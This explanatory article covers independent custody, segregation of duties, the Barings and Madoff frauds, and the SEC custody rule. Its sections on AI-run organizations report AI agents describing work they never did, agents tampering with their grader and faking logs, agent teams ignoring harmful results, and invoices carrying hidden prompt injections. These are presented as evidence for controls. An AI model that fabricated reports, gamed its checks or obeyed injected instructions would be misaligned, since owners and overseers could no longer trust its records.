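# Independent custody and segregation of duties: keeping key facts outside a reporter's control

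## What it means to keep key facts out of a reporter's hands

Independent custody and segregation of duties are two long-established ways to make an organization's statements about itself checkable. Independent custody means that someone other than the organization holds its assets, or its clients' assets, and keeps a separate record of them. Segregation of duties means that an organization divides the handling of money or property among several people, so that no single person can both take something and hide the loss. Banks, investment funds, brokers and government agencies use both.

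Independent custody and segregation of duties address the same problem. An organization that both holds an asset and keeps the records of it can produce a false report that is consistent in every detail. The client's statement, the ledger and the trade confirmations all match because one party wrote them, so even a careful reader will find nothing wrong. A senior examiner at the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) said in Stabroek News' *Blistering report faults SEC for Madoff misses* (2009) that people who run Ponzi schemes, which pay earlier investors with later investors' money, are "not going to hesitate to lie to create records", and that some verification by an independent third party is therefore essential.

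Bernard Madoff, a New York investment adviser, held his clients' assets himself and sent them statements of trades that never took place, until the fraud collapsed in December 2008. The SEC had examined his firm several times, but the SEC Office of Inspector General's *Review and Analysis of OCIE Examinations of Bernard L. Madoff Investment Securities* (2009) found that examiners never obtained trading data from an independent source, which would probably have shown that the trades were fictitious.

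FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that went bankrupt in November 2022, mixed customers' assets with those of an affiliated trading firm, according to testimony in The Block's *FTX CEO Ray details firm's lack of controls, sophistication under SBF*. John Ray, who took over as chief executive, wrote that he had never seen such a complete failure of corporate controls (quoted in Axios, *Bankrupt FTX's new chief describes "unprecedented" failure of corporate controls*, 2022).

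The reporter is the organization whose statements about itself somebody wants to check. The relying party is the client, investor, owner or regulator who acts on those statements. A custodian holds assets for their owner and keeps its own record of them, as a bank does when it holds shares for a pension fund. In self-custody, the reporter or a company it controls holds the assets. Madoff's clients and FTX's customers depended on self-custody.

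### The four functions

Handling an asset involves four jobs that different people can do. Authorization means approving a transaction. Custody means controlling the asset itself, such as the cash in a drawer, the shares in an account, or the key that moves cryptocurrency. Recording means entering the transaction in the books. Reconciliation means comparing two separately kept records of the same thing and explaining every difference.

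The *Segregation of Duties Handbook* illustrates the division of duties with a local government's banking. One employee, Robert, handles the cash that customers pay in, but he cannot adjust the ledger or move funds between accounts. Three colleagues handle the recording, deposit checks and transfers, and none of them has access to customers' payments. Robert could still pocket a payment, but he could not alter the books to hide the gap, and the colleague who checks deposits would have a fair chance of noticing it.

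Lists of the functions differ a little. The University of Northern Iowa's *Segregation of Duties (SOD)* names custody, authorization and recording, and states the underlying rule that no employee or group of employees should be able both to commit an error or fraud and to conceal it. In *Standards for Internal Control in the Federal Government* (2025), the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, adds the review of transactions. Reconciliation is worth counting separately because a discrepancy is often the only trace of a theft, and a bookkeeper who also reconciles the accounts can explain away a discrepancy he caused.

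### Reconciliation and the second record

Suppose a fund tells its investors that it owns 100 units of some share. The fund's own ledger also shows 100. The custodian that holds the fund's shares has a record of 40. Write R for the quantity the fund reports and H for the quantity held according to the custodian. The reconciliation difference is then

D = R − H = 100 − 40 = 60.

Comparing the report with the fund's own ledger gives a difference of 100 − 100 = 0. For an investor, this is no evidence of what the fund owns, because the fund wrote both numbers and could have made them match whether it owned 100 units, 40 or none.

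A difference of 60 does not by itself prove theft. A fund may record a purchase on the day it agrees to buy, while the custodian records the shares when they arrive. If the fund bought 5 units yesterday, then 5 of the missing 60 may be in transit. Whoever reconciles the records can test this by checking the custodian's record again after the delivery date. If H has risen to 45, the explanation holds and 55 units are still unaccounted for. If H is still 40, the explanation has failed. Since explanations usually come from the reporter, they need outside evidence just as the original figure did.

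The comparison also has to cover each asset separately. If a fund is missing 30 reported units of one share but holds 30 unreported units of another at the same price, the total difference is zero.

How far a match should reassure anyone depends on who controls H. Take an investor who thinks that one report in ten from funds of this kind is false. If the fund can write the second record, that record will match the report whether the report is true or false, and the investor who sees the match should go on thinking that the chance of a false report is one in ten. Now suppose that an independent custodian keeps the record. Suppose also that true reports always match it once someone has sorted out the timing differences, and that a false report manages to match it one time in twenty. The probability that a matching report is false is now

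(0.1 × 0.05) / (0.1 × 0.05 + 0.9 × 1) ≈ 0.0055,

or about 1 in 180. The inputs are only illustrative. But the whole improvement comes from the one-in-twenty figure, and a reporter that gains control of the second record can make a false report match every time, which puts the investor back at one in ten.

### Three conditions for an outside check

An outside record can therefore check a report only when three things are true:

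- The reporter cannot alter the outside record.
- The record reaches the relying party directly.
- Someone compares it with the report.

The fund in the example could get around any one of these. If its own staff enter the balances in the custodian's system, or if the custodian is its subsidiary, the fund can have the 40 recorded as 100 at the source. A less obvious failure occurs when an honest outside firm keeps the record but fills it in from the reporter's messages without looking at the assets. The reporter cannot change that record afterwards, but it doesn't need to, because it supplied the contents.

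Even when the custodian's record is accurate, the fund can collect a genuine statement showing 40 units, change the figure and send the altered copy to its investors. Direct confirmation prevents this because the outside record-keeper sends the information straight to the relying party.

Comparison is perhaps the easiest condition to neglect, since it requires no new institution, only somebody's time. Madoff gave the SEC his account number at the Depository Trust Company, a clearing agency with its own records of share holdings, and expected one call there to end the fraud. According to the ABA Journal, the SEC never checked. The SEC Office of Inspector General later recommended that examiners always verify a sample of transactions with an independent third party and have direct access to the databases of self-regulatory organizations, the industry bodies that oversee brokers. Those recommendations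 address comparison and delivery. The remaining condition was already met, because the depository's record was outside Madoff's control.

### Separation inside an organization and between organizations

Dividing all four functions among an organization's own employees makes it harder for a cashier to steal, but it helps an outside investor much less, because everyone in the chain answers to the same management. A treasurer and a bookkeeper who both report to the chief executive are independent of each other but not of the chief executive. GAO acknowledges in its standards that segregation of duties reduces the risk of managers overriding the controls but cannot rule it out, because two or more employees may collude.

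Separating duties within an organization mainly protects it against its own staff. To protect a relying party against the organization itself, another organization has to perform at least one of the functions, most often custody. The custodian has its own managers and legal duties, and other clients it could lose, so a reporter that wants a false record must deceive or corrupt a second firm.

Independent custody makes fraud harder but not impossible, and how much harder depends on the custodian. A small custodian that earns most of its fees from one fund has less reason to resist that fund than a large bank does. A custodian in the reporter's corporate group adds little protection, which is why the definition of self-custody includes companies that the reporter controls.

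Independent custody also depends on segregation of duties, because the custodian has its own cashiers and bookkeepers, and its record is only as reliable as the division of duties among them.

### Exposing a false report and blocking an action

Suppose the custodian in the example releases assets whenever the fund alone tells it to. The fund's manager orders 60 units sent to a private account, and the custodian complies and records the new balance of 40. Even if all three conditions hold and the investors learn the truth the next morning, they have still lost 60 units, because the arrangement exposed the false report but did not stop the transfer.

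Now suppose the custodian releases units only in exchange for payment of their market price into the fund's account, or only with a second signature from someone who represents the investors. The manager's order fails and the 60 units stay where they are. This arrangement blocks the action because the reporter cannot carry it out without an outside party's cooperation.

GAO makes a similar distinction between detective controls, which discover an unwanted event after it has occurred, and preventive controls, which aim to stop it from happening. In its standards, GAO tells managers to consider preventive controls first because they are generally more cost-efficient, and notes that a detective control is effective only if correction follows promptly. Timing is often decisive for a relying party. If a shortfall is discovered within a day, a court may be able to freeze the money, but after ten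 years the discovery mostly helps establish how much was lost.

Blocking has drawbacks that exposure does not. It slows down honest transactions, and the outside party must be available and able to tell a proper instruction from an improper one. It also covers only actions that must pass through the outside party. For example, a custodian that can refuse to release shares cannot stop the fund from borrowing heavily elsewhere.

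Blocking also doesn't automatically provide information. If a safe has two locks and different people hold the keys, neither can open it alone, but the owner can't tell from the locks what is inside. An arrangement can expose, block, or do both, so it is worth asking which a given arrangement does.

### Organizations run by AI

An AI-run organization is one in which AI systems make most of the operating decisions and produce most of the records and reports. It can still employ people. Andon Labs, for example, sets up businesses for management by AI agents, which are AI systems that take a series of actions towards a goal. The lead agent at its café advertised for a barista, interviewed candidates by telephone and made offers (Fortune, 2026). Human employees do the physical work. Gil (2026) reported in *This Startup Wants to Buy a Company Just to See What* that another firm, Skyfall AI, planned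 to go further by spending up to $1 million on a small software or online retail business and letting its AI oversee areas including pricing, finance and operations.

AI-run organizations tend to concentrate the functions that internal controls are meant to divide. In Andon Labs' *On Running a Real Business*, the AI manager of a shop says it has access to the bank account, procurement, inventory and sales data, and hiring. One system can thus order the goods, pay for them, record them and report on them to the owner. A human sole trader can do the same, but is usually reporting on his own money, whereas the AI manager is reporting on the owner's, and the owner depends on that report.

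Such a manager can give a false report without meaning to deceive anyone. The journalist Evan Ratliff founded HurumoAI, a start-up in which every other member of staff was an AI agent, and found that the agents would telephone him to describe work they had never done. In Scientific American's *What happens when you let AI agents run an entire start-up*, he estimated that about 10 percent of what they told him was "completely made-up". This is a rough estimate from one small company, and newer agents may do better or worse. According to R&D World, whatever an agent invented stayed in its memory, and the agent later recalled it as true. An owner who checked the agents' reports against their memories would therefore have found agreement, because the agents had produced both, just as Madoff had produced both his statements and his ledger.

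More capable agents have also falsified records in ways that are harder to explain as confusion. In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) cite a July 2026 incident in which agents being tested tampered with the program grading them and faked the logs of what they had done. The paper concludes that the system watching an agent, and never the agent itself, should write the record of what the agent did. This applies the separation of custody from recording to AI agents, and it seems right, though incomplete.

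How far the separation goes depends on who runs the monitoring system. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan et al., 2026) uses the term "singular governance" for a deployment in which one organization governs every agent and has unilateral reach over the whole system. Such a company can give payments to one agent, bookkeeping to another and monitoring to a third. This may catch many errors, though perhaps fewer if all three agents are copies of one model and share its faults. To an investor or regulator, however, this is still separation inside one organization, because whoever controls the company's systems can change the monitoring log as easily as the ledger.

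## Dividing authorization, custody and record-keeping inside an organization

Suppose a company buys 200 office chairs at $150 each. A department head requests them and a purchasing manager authorizes the order. When the chairs arrive, a warehouse worker counts them, signs for them and takes custody of them. An accounts clerk receives the supplier's invoice for $30,000 and compares it with the order and the delivery note, a check called a three-way match. If all three documents agree, the clerk records the debt in the ledger. The treasurer, who has custody of the company's money, then pays. At the end of the month, someone who handled none of these steps reconciles the bank statement with the ledger.

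If the warehouse worker counted only 180 chairs, the invoice is $3,000 too high and the clerk holds the payment until somebody explains the gap. The supplier may have sent too few chairs, or somebody may have stolen 20 before the count, and the match does not show which. The match works only because the documents come from people with different access. The purchasing manager cannot write a delivery note, and the clerk cannot send money.

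Earlier, somebody had to add the supplier and its bank account number to the company's list of approved suppliers. This step is easy to overlook because no money moves, but every later check relies on the list being correct.

### Incompatible duties

Two duties are incompatible if a person who holds both can take something and hide the loss, or bypass a check meant to involve someone else.

| One person can both... | Fraud this permits | Who could notice if the duties were separate |
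|---|---|---|
| Create a supplier and release payments | Register a company he owns and pay it for nothing | Whoever checks new suppliers |
| Approve an order and confirm delivery | Pay for goods that never came and share the money with the supplier | The warehouse worker |
| Change a supplier's bank details and approve its invoices | Send a genuine payment to his own account | Whoever telephones the supplier to confirm the change |
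| Hold cash and write the cash ledger | Pocket a customer's payment and cancel the debt in the books | The bookkeeper, who still shows the customer as owing |
| Make payments and reconcile the bank account | Pay himself and list the gap as a timing difference | The person who reconciles |
| Add staff to the payroll and send out wages | Pay an employee who does not exist | The manager who confirms the staff list |
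| Keep stock and adjust the stock records | Take goods and write them off as damaged | The person who counts the stock |
| Trade and settle the trades | Hide losing trades | The settlement staff |

What employees steal seems to depend a good deal on what they have access to. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners collects cases of people defrauding their own employers. In its *Occupational Fraud 2026*, 27 percent of the cases involving accounting staff included tampering with checks or other payments, compared with 4 percent of those involving operations staff.

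### Barings

Barings, a London merchant bank more than 230 years old, collapsed in February 1995 after Nick Leeson, a trader in Singapore, hid his losses for over two years. Leeson was general manager and head trader of a subsidiary, Barings Futures Singapore. A futures contract is an agreement to buy or sell something at a fixed price on a later date. Leeson had authority to buy futures on either the Singapore or the Osaka exchange and sell matching ones on the other when the prices differed slightly. This business, called arbitrage, should have carried little risk because the purchases and sales offset each other.

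Banks normally separate the front office, which trades, from the back office, which confirms the trades, moves the money and keeps the records, but Leeson ran both.

Nick Leeson hid his losses in an error account numbered 88888. According to Maitland Chambers' summary of a later court case, *Barings Plc (In Liquidation) v Coopers & Lybrand (2003)*, he booked unauthorized bets there and moved positions there when his purchases and sales didn't match at the end of the day. He also used the account to improve the prices of legitimate trades. For example, if the arbitrage business sold a contract for 100, he could book the sale at 105 and charge the extra 5 to account 88888. Barings would see the extra 5 in profit but not the matching loss, because he left the account out of the reports to London.

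A large deficit would have stood out on a reporting date, so Leeson brought the balance to zero before each one. In September 1992 he did this by recording a payment from London as received on 30 September, though it arrived on 1 October. From February 1993 he made false entries at the end of most months and reversed them the next day. He also sold options, contracts that give the buyer a right to trade at a set price. Buyers paid him immediately, which reduced the recorded deficit, but Barings took on the risk of far larger payments later. The Independent reported that he had told his staff to shred one copy of the account's statements and hand him the other.

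The bets also required cash, because an exchange requires a deposit, called margin, against possible losses. Leeson first used surplus margin from customers. By early 1994 he needed more and began asking London for dollars that he did not link to any particular customer. He also reduced the margin the exchange required by offsetting positions in account 88888 against a client's opposite positions in the figures he submitted, as The Independent described.

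The Chancellor of the Exchequer told Parliament that the hidden loss had passed £20 million by the end of 1993 and £200 million by the end of 1994 (Hansard, 1995). Japanese share prices then fell, against Leeson's bets, and by late February the loss was £827 million. Closing the remaining positions brought it to £927 million, according to the Reserve Bank of Australia's *Implications of the Barings Collapse for Bank Supervisors* (1995). The whole group's recorded capital was about £350 million, and its draft accounts for 1994 had shown a pre-tax profit of £102 million.

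The Board of Banking Supervision's official inquiry, published in July 1995 as *Report into the collapse of Barings Bank*, blamed Leeson's concealed trading, serious failures of control and managerial confusion. According to the Chancellor's summary in Hansard, managers in London sent money to Singapore without any independent check on the requests and never tried to reconcile them with known trading positions. They believed they were lending clients more than £300 million, yet the clients had put up only about £31 million in collateral.

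An internal audit in August 1994 had also warned Barings of an "excessive concentration of powers" in Leeson's hands, as quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Barings Brass Apparently Knew of Risky Investments* (1995). The auditors recommended that he give up the back office, but Barings did not make the change. According to The Independent, inspectors in Singapore later concluded that the group could probably have avoided collapse by acting at any time before February 1995. Leeson declined to cooperate with the London inquiry, legal obstacles kept documents in Singapore, and the board could not establish whether he had acted alone.

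It is somewhat debatable how much of this to blame on the double role. In the later case, about the Singapore subsidiary's auditors, the judge held that small brokers there usually had one person in charge of both offices and that this raised the risk only minimally. But the judge was assessing what auditors should have suspected in 1992 and 1993, and the double role could still have made the fraud much easier once Leeson had decided on it.

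The same judgment shows how comparing balances could have exposed him. The exchange required the firm to collect more margin from customers than it passed on, so the margin the firm held for customers should have exceeded the amount the exchange owed it. In the 1993 accounts it was less than that amount, which meant the firm was trading for itself. The auditors had both numbers, and the judge found them negligent for failing to investigate.

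Leeson did have back-office staff. They worked for him, however, so dividing the paperwork among them gave London no protection.

### Separation of duty in computer systems

Accounting software can refuse to let one person do two incompatible jobs. Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder called the underlying principle "separation of privilege" in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). A lock that needs two keys is more robust than a lock that needs one, because different people or programs can hold the keys, so that no single accident, deception or breach of trust is enough to open it.

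David Clark and David Wilson worked out a version for business records in *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies* (1987). They argued that military security concentrated on keeping secrets, whereas companies worried more about fraud and error. In their model, users can change important data only by running approved programs, called transformation procedures, each of which takes the data from one valid state to another. For example, a procedure that records the payment for the chairs has to reduce both the company's cash and its debt to the supplier by $30,000.

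The system stores each permission as a triple of user, procedure and data:

(Ana, approve order, purchase orders)

(Ben, record delivery, stock ledger)

In the Clark-Wilson model, the system keeps a list of which users may run which programs on which data, and it refuses any action that is not on the list. Somebody also has to check that the list divides the duties properly. If a clerk who orders goods could also record deliveries, she could order from an accomplice and confirm a delivery that never came. Clark and Wilson's most basic rule for separating duties is that a person who can create or certify a program may not run it on live data. Otherwise a programmer could write a payment program with a hidden exception for himself and then use it.

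Many companies now attach permissions to roles, such as "buyer" or "approver", and then give people roles. This is role-based access control. Let R be a set of conflicting roles. Static separation of duty means that no user u may ever hold two of them:

|roles(u) ∩ R| < 2 for every user u.

Dynamic separation is looser. A user may hold both roles but may not use both in the same session s, the period between logging in and logging out:

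|active roles(s) ∩ R| < 2 for every session s.

A small office may need the looser rule, since Ana and Ben may have to cover for each other. But taken literally, the rule lets Ana log in as a buyer, enter a payment, log out, then log back in as an approver and approve it. To prevent this, the software has to record who entered each payment and block that person from approving it in any later session.

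Static separation would have kept Leeson out of the settlement records, as long as he could not change the list of roles. To address this risk, Clark and Wilson's model bars anyone who can change the permissions for a procedure from running it.

### Collusion and override

Dividing duties fails if the people who hold them collude. Clark and Wilson suggested choosing the people for each operation at random, so that accomplices cannot count on handling the same transaction. If a company assigns each invoice at random to one of ten approvers, and one of them is corrupt, a clerk's false invoice reaches the accomplice one time in ten. Three false invoices all reach the accomplice one time in a thousand (0.1³), and otherwise an honest approver sees at least one of them.

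Assigning approvers at random does little to stop a manager who supervises all of them. Management override occurs when someone with authority over a control bypasses it or tells staff to skip it. Investigators surveyed by ACFE named a lack of internal controls as the main weakness in 33 percent of fraud cases, an override of existing controls in 19 percent and a lack of management review in 18 percent.

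Losses rise steeply with the number of people involved and with their rank:

| Who committed the fraud | Share of cases | Median loss |
|---|---|---|
| One person | 51% | $55,000 |
| Two people | 18% | $125,000 |
| Three or more people | 31% | $324,000 |
| Employee | 41% | $50,000 |
| Manager | 41% | $125,000 |
| Owner or executive | 16% | $475,000 |

These figures come from a nonrandom online survey that ACFE ran from July to September 2025. ACFE asked certified fraud examiners to describe the largest case each had investigated since January 2024, and used 2,402 of the 10,276 responses. The investigation had to be complete, and the examiner had to be reasonably sure who was responsible. Small frauds are probably underrepresented because examiners described only their largest case. Undiscovered frauds, which may include the most successful collusion, are missing altogether.

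The figures also do not prove that an accomplice makes a theft larger, since a large theft may require more people. Every case in the survey is a fraud by someone against their own employer, so the survey is weak evidence about organizations that deceive their clients.

### Dividing duties among AI agents

The closest evidence on whether AI agents with divided duties would catch one another's mistakes comes from AI software teams. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single AI agents with teams of nine, in which a manager split up the work and eight coders each wrote one part. All the agents in a team ran on the same Claude model and shared one goal.

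In one task the agents wrote a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95 percent of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient. It could not do both, so the agents had to choose which target to miss. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the program had to treat at least 27 people at $4,000 each. Even if it discharged the other 73 at $500 each, the average would be $1,445. In a second task, the agents had to trade off page views against avoiding misinformation in a news recommender. The researchers ran each arrangement about 30 times per model.

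Teams sacrificed more safety than single agents did. The table gives the shortfall in percentage points on two safety measures, the share of sepsis cases caught and the share of recommended articles that were not misinformation.

| Model | Sepsis task | News task |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 59 | 3 |
| Opus 4.7 | 36 | 17 |
| Opus 4.6 | 35 | 12 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 1 | 14 |
| Opus 4.1 | 5 | 15 |

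Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five, had the largest gap on one task and the smallest on the other, so a company could not use a team's behavior on one job to predict its behavior on the next.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams tested the finished program less often, and when they saw harmful results, they more often ignored them, explained them away or left them to another agent. Averaged over the models, a single agent caught 24 percentage points more sepsis cases than a team. Once the researchers accounted for whether any agent had tested the program, noticed harm and tried to fix it, the difference fell to 4 points. On the news task, the same behaviors explained only 16 percent of the gap, and that result was not statistically significant. The researchers observed these behaviors rather than assigning them, so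 even the sepsis result only suggests a cause.

The remedies matter most for internal control. Requiring a reviewer to approve each part did not reliably help, even when the reviewer was told to consider the whole system's safety. The most reliable remedy combined a written safety specification with one agent responsible for the finished product's safety.

That agent could also edit any file, no matter who wrote it. In a payment system, the same power would let one agent change the invoice, the delivery note and the ledger. Barings' auditors objected to this concentration of control. A safer design would let the responsible agent read every record and put a payment on hold, but not change any records. The experiment did not include this design, so whether it would work as well is unknown.

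The experiment also involved no money and no agent trying to cheat, so it is evidence about neglect rather than fraud. It still suggests how a false invoice could get through. An agent assigned to match documents may notice that a supplier shares an address with an employee and pass the invoice anyway, because checking suppliers is another agent's job.

Suppose two copies of one model check every invoice, and each copy misses one false invoice in ten. If their errors are independent, both miss 1 percent of the false invoices (0.1 × 0.1). If the second copy misses everything the first one misses, both miss 10 percent, and the second check adds nothing.

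Using different models would reduce that problem, but one administrator would still control them all. In the software that Srinivasan and colleagues used, a single configuration file sets every agent's model, role, tools and contacts. Anyone who controls such a file in a company can give the payment agent access to the ledger, or instruct the reconciling agent to ignore one supplier, without anyone else's agreement.

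Leeson needed his clerks to follow his instructions, and a clerk can refuse, resign or go to the police. Tips exposed 43 percent of the frauds in ACFE's cases, and 55 percent of tips came from employees, so employees' tips exposed roughly a quarter of the frauds. A clerk who loses her job still knows what she saw. An AI agent might also refuse or report, but the administrator can delete its memory and run it again with different instructions.

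Dividing duties among agents can still limit the damage from errors and outside attacks. If a forged invoice contains hidden instructions that mislead the agent reading it, the thief gains much less when that agent cannot make payments. This holds only if the payment system itself rejects the agent's requests. Merely instructing the agent not to make payments is much weaker protection, because the instructions in the invoice may override that one.

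## How the US custody rule for investment advisers works

An investment adviser in the United States decides what its clients' money buys. SEC rule 206(4)-2, usually called the custody rule, is meant to prevent the adviser from also being the client's only source of information about where the money is. The SEC made the rule under the Investment Advisers Act of 1940, and it applies to SEC-registered advisers that have custody of clients' funds or securities.

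### When an adviser has custody

Under the rule, an adviser has custody of a client's assets if it holds them or has the power to take possession of them. Suppose Dana, an adviser, manages $500,000 in shares and cash that her client Ortiz keeps in a bank account. If Dana has a power of attorney that lets her withdraw cash from the account, she has custody even if she never withdraws any. An adviser also has custody if it is the general partner of a fund or the trustee of a client's trust, because those positions give it legal control of the assets.

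The power to trade normally doesn't count as custody. When Dana sells Ortiz's shares, the buyer's cash goes into the same account, so she can make bad investments but can't take the proceeds. The boundary is less clear in practice, because the client's contract with the bank may give the adviser wider powers than the adviser asked for. In October 2026 the SEC proposed to resolve this by letting advisers trade at their own discretion without triggering the custody requirements (Shaw, 2026, *SEC seeks to ease advisors' custody burdens with discretionary trading*).

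### Qualified custodians and direct statements

An adviser with custody must generally keep clients' assets with a qualified custodian. The custodian can be a bank or savings association with federally insured deposits, a registered broker-dealer, a registered futures broker, or a foreign financial institution that meets certain conditions. The account must be in the client's name, or in the adviser's name as agent or trustee if it holds only clients' assets.

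When Dana opens an account for Ortiz, she must promptly tell him in writing who the custodian is and how it holds his assets. The custodian then sends him a statement at least every quarter as direct confirmation of his holdings.

Dana must reasonably believe, after "due inquiry", that the custodian sends the statements. The SEC (2010) explained in *Custody of Funds or Securities of Clients by Investment Advisers* that receiving a copy of each statement could satisfy this requirement, but seeing the statements on the custodian's website would not, because that shows only that they are available. If Dana sends her own statements, her notice must also urge Ortiz to compare them with the custodian's.

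The comparison is still up to Ortiz, and a client who trusts his adviser may never open the bank's envelope.

### The surprise examination

Once a year an independent public accountant checks the clients' assets. The accountant chooses the date, varies it from year to year and gives the adviser no warning. An adviser who knew the date could borrow money to cover a shortfall and repay it the next day, much as Leeson cleared account 88888 before each reporting date.

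The accountant asks the custodian to confirm what it holds and compares the answer with the adviser's books. The accountant also writes to clients, usually a sample, to confirm their balances, deposits and withdrawals.

By writing to clients, the accountant can catch thefts that can't be detected from the custodian's record. Suppose Dana sends $120,000 of Ortiz's money to herself and enters it in her books as a withdrawal by the client. The bank's record and her books then both correctly show $380,000, so reconciling them turns up no difference. The accountant can learn only from Ortiz that he never asked for the money.

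An accountant who finds a material discrepancy must notify the SEC within one business day. Otherwise the accountant files a certificate within 120 days of the examination. An accountant who resigns or loses the job must file a statement about the departure within four business days, which makes it harder for an adviser to replace a difficult accountant quietly.

The examination is weakest at detecting undisclosed accounts, because the accountant works largely from the adviser's list of clients. If Dana deposits a new client's check in a private account and leaves that client off the list, the sample can't include him.

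### Three exceptions

Many advisers take their fees straight from clients' accounts. If Dana charges 1 percent a year, she withdraws $1,250 from Ortiz's $500,000 each quarter, and this gives her custody. But an adviser that has custody only for this reason doesn't need a surprise examination. Ortiz still gets the custodian's statement, which shows each deduction. The custodian may not know what fee Ortiz agreed to, so Ortiz has to notice if Dana takes too much.

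Another exception covers pooled funds, such as hedge funds. A fund can skip the surprise examination and the custodians' statements if it sends its investors audited accounts within 120 days of the end of its financial year. The auditor must be independent and subject to inspection by the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees auditors in the United States. The exception is practical because a custodian's list of a fund's holdings would not tell an investor what her share is worth. But she never sees the custodian's record and relies on the auditor to have contacted the custodian.

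Finally, some privately offered securities don't need a custodian. An example is a stake in a small company that is recorded only in the company's own register, under the client's name. Nobody can transfer the stake without the company's consent, so a thief would need the company's cooperation. The accountant still has to verify the stake, normally by asking the company, and a pooled fund can use the exception only if it has the audit. The register is a good outside record only if the company is independent of the adviser, and not run by the adviser's friends, for example.

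### When the adviser is also the custodian

The rule does not require an independent custodian. If an adviser is a bank or broker-dealer, or belongs to the same group as one, that firm can hold the clients' assets. The SEC allows this self-custody on two further conditions.

The first is an annual internal control report, in which an independent accountant gives an opinion on whether the custodian's controls are suitable and work as intended. The accountant must also verify that the custodian's records reconcile with those of a custodian outside the group. For example, if an affiliated broker records that it holds 10,000 shares for clients, the accountant checks this against the records of the depository or bank where the broker keeps them. This provides a record from outside the group, although the depository's records usually show only the broker's total, not how much belongs to Ortiz.

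The second condition is that the PCAOB registers the accountant and regularly inspects its work. This matters because the adviser chooses and pays the accountant. The same accountant, or another that meets the same condition, carries out the surprise examination. An adviser can skip that examination if it has custody only through an affiliate and can show that the two operate independently, but it still needs the control report.

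The SEC said the amendments were meant "to encourage the use of independent custodians". They do this mainly by making it more expensive to use a custodian that isn't independent. That may be a reasonable compromise for a large bank with many outside clients. It gives much less protection where one person controls both the adviser and the custodian, because that person can override the procedures described in a control report after the accountant leaves.

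### The 1,300 letters

The SEC proposed these conditions in May 2009, a few months after Madoff's arrest. It also cited a series of other cases, including one in which it alleged that an adviser's co-founder had stolen more than $6 million from investors and falsified clients' account statements. The agency conceded that no rule would prevent all fraud, but expected this one to deter some and expose the rest sooner, while losses were smaller.

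More than 1,300 comment letters followed. About 1,100 were form letters, or close to it, from smaller advisory firms, so the total reflects how well the industry organized more than the range of its arguments. Most commenters supported the aim but objected to significant parts of how the SEC planned to achieve it. They mainly wanted an exemption for advisers that have custody only because they deduct fees, and the SEC agreed to it.

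The SEC kept its proposal to require that custodians send account statements directly to clients. Previously, an adviser could send the quarterly statements itself if it underwent a surprise examination. Most commenters on this point supported the change and said direct delivery was already best practice. A few, including an American Bar Association committee, objected that some clients want to hide their identity from the custodian. The SEC answered that contracts could protect privacy and that, after the recent frauds, the benefits of direct delivery substantially outweighed this concern.

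This trade-off seems sensible because fee deduction exposes a client to fairly small, visible losses, while an adviser that writes the only statement a client sees can hide a loss of any size.

### From 1962 to 2009

The SEC has changed its mind more than once about whether to rely on an outside custodian or an outside accountant.

| Version | Who holds the assets | Who sends the statements | Surprise examination |
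|---|---|---|---|
| 1962 | The adviser may hold securities itself, if it keeps them separate; cash goes into a bank | The adviser | Every year |
| 2003 | A qualified custodian, in most cases | The custodian, or the adviser if it has an examination | Only if the adviser sends the statements |
| 2009 | A qualified custodian, in most cases | The custodian | Every year, with exceptions |

Under the 1962 version of the rule, the main outside check was a yearly visit from an accountant. In 2003 the SEC required advisers to use qualified custodians and dropped the visit for those whose custodians sent account statements directly to clients. That saved money, but nobody had to ask clients whether they had authorized their withdrawals. The 2009 amendments, which took effect in March 2010, combined the accountant's visit with the custodian's statements.

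### The safeguarding proposal of 2023

The SEC's *Safeguarding Advisory Client Assets* (2023) proposed replacing the custody rule with a broader one. The existing rule covers only "funds and securities". The new one would have covered nearly everything an adviser manages for a client, including crypto-assets and physical property, and would have treated discretionary trading authority as custody.

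It would also have required a qualified custodian to have "possession or control" of an asset, meaning that nobody could change the asset's ownership without the custodian taking part. The SEC wanted custodians to be able to block a transfer as well as record it. Advisers would also have had to obtain written assurances from custodians, including a promise to compensate clients for losses caused by the custodian's negligence.

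The proposal was hardest to apply to crypto. Mark Uyeda, an SEC commissioner, voted to publish it but pointed out that an adviser trading on a crypto platform would often break the new rule, because the platforms probably weren't qualified custodians. Katten's *SEC Proposes Amendments to the Custody Rule* reports that he also noted banking regulators' doubts about banks holding crypto. Advisers would have had to use custodians that other regulators were discouraging from offering the service.

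The SEC withdrew the proposal in June 2025 after strong industry opposition. When custody returned to the agency's agenda, lawyers could not tell whether it planned to amend the existing rule or revive the proposal, according to Bressler's *Custody Rule or Perhaps the Safeguarding Rule Is Back*.

### The position in late 2026

The 2009 version is still in force, and the SEC still enforces it. Morrison Foerster's *Top 5 SEC Enforcement Developments for October 2026* (2026) includes a settlement with an adviser over custody rule violations.

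The first difficulty with crypto-assets is whether the rule applies, since a token may be neither "funds" nor a security. The *Custody Rule Modernization Model Framework* (2025), which lawyers for crypto investors sent to the SEC, argues that advisers need clear safeguarding standards whether or not it does.

Where the rule does apply, the usual qualified custodians may hold crypto. It was unclear whether state-chartered trust companies, which specialize in holding assets for others, also qualified. They count as banks only if a substantial part of their business is taking deposits or using powers like those of a national bank's trust department, and National Law Review reported that this uncertainty had held back the supply of crypto custodians. Akin Gump's *SEC Allows State-Chartered Trust Companies to Serve as Crypto Custodians* (2025) describes a letter of September 30, 2025, in which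 SEC staff said they would not recommend action against advisers that use these companies. According to Dechert (2025), the staff noted that states license and examine the companies, and that the companies keep keys offline and have annual audits. An adviser has to check each year that its trust company still qualifies. The letter states only the staff's intentions, however, and is easier to reverse than a rule.

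Broker-dealers can hold crypto-assets that are securities. According to Fintech and Digital Assets' *SEC Staff Provides Clarity on the Custody of Cryptoasset Securities* (2026), under a December 2025 SEC staff statement they should probably not do so if they know of serious security or operational problems in the network that records the asset.

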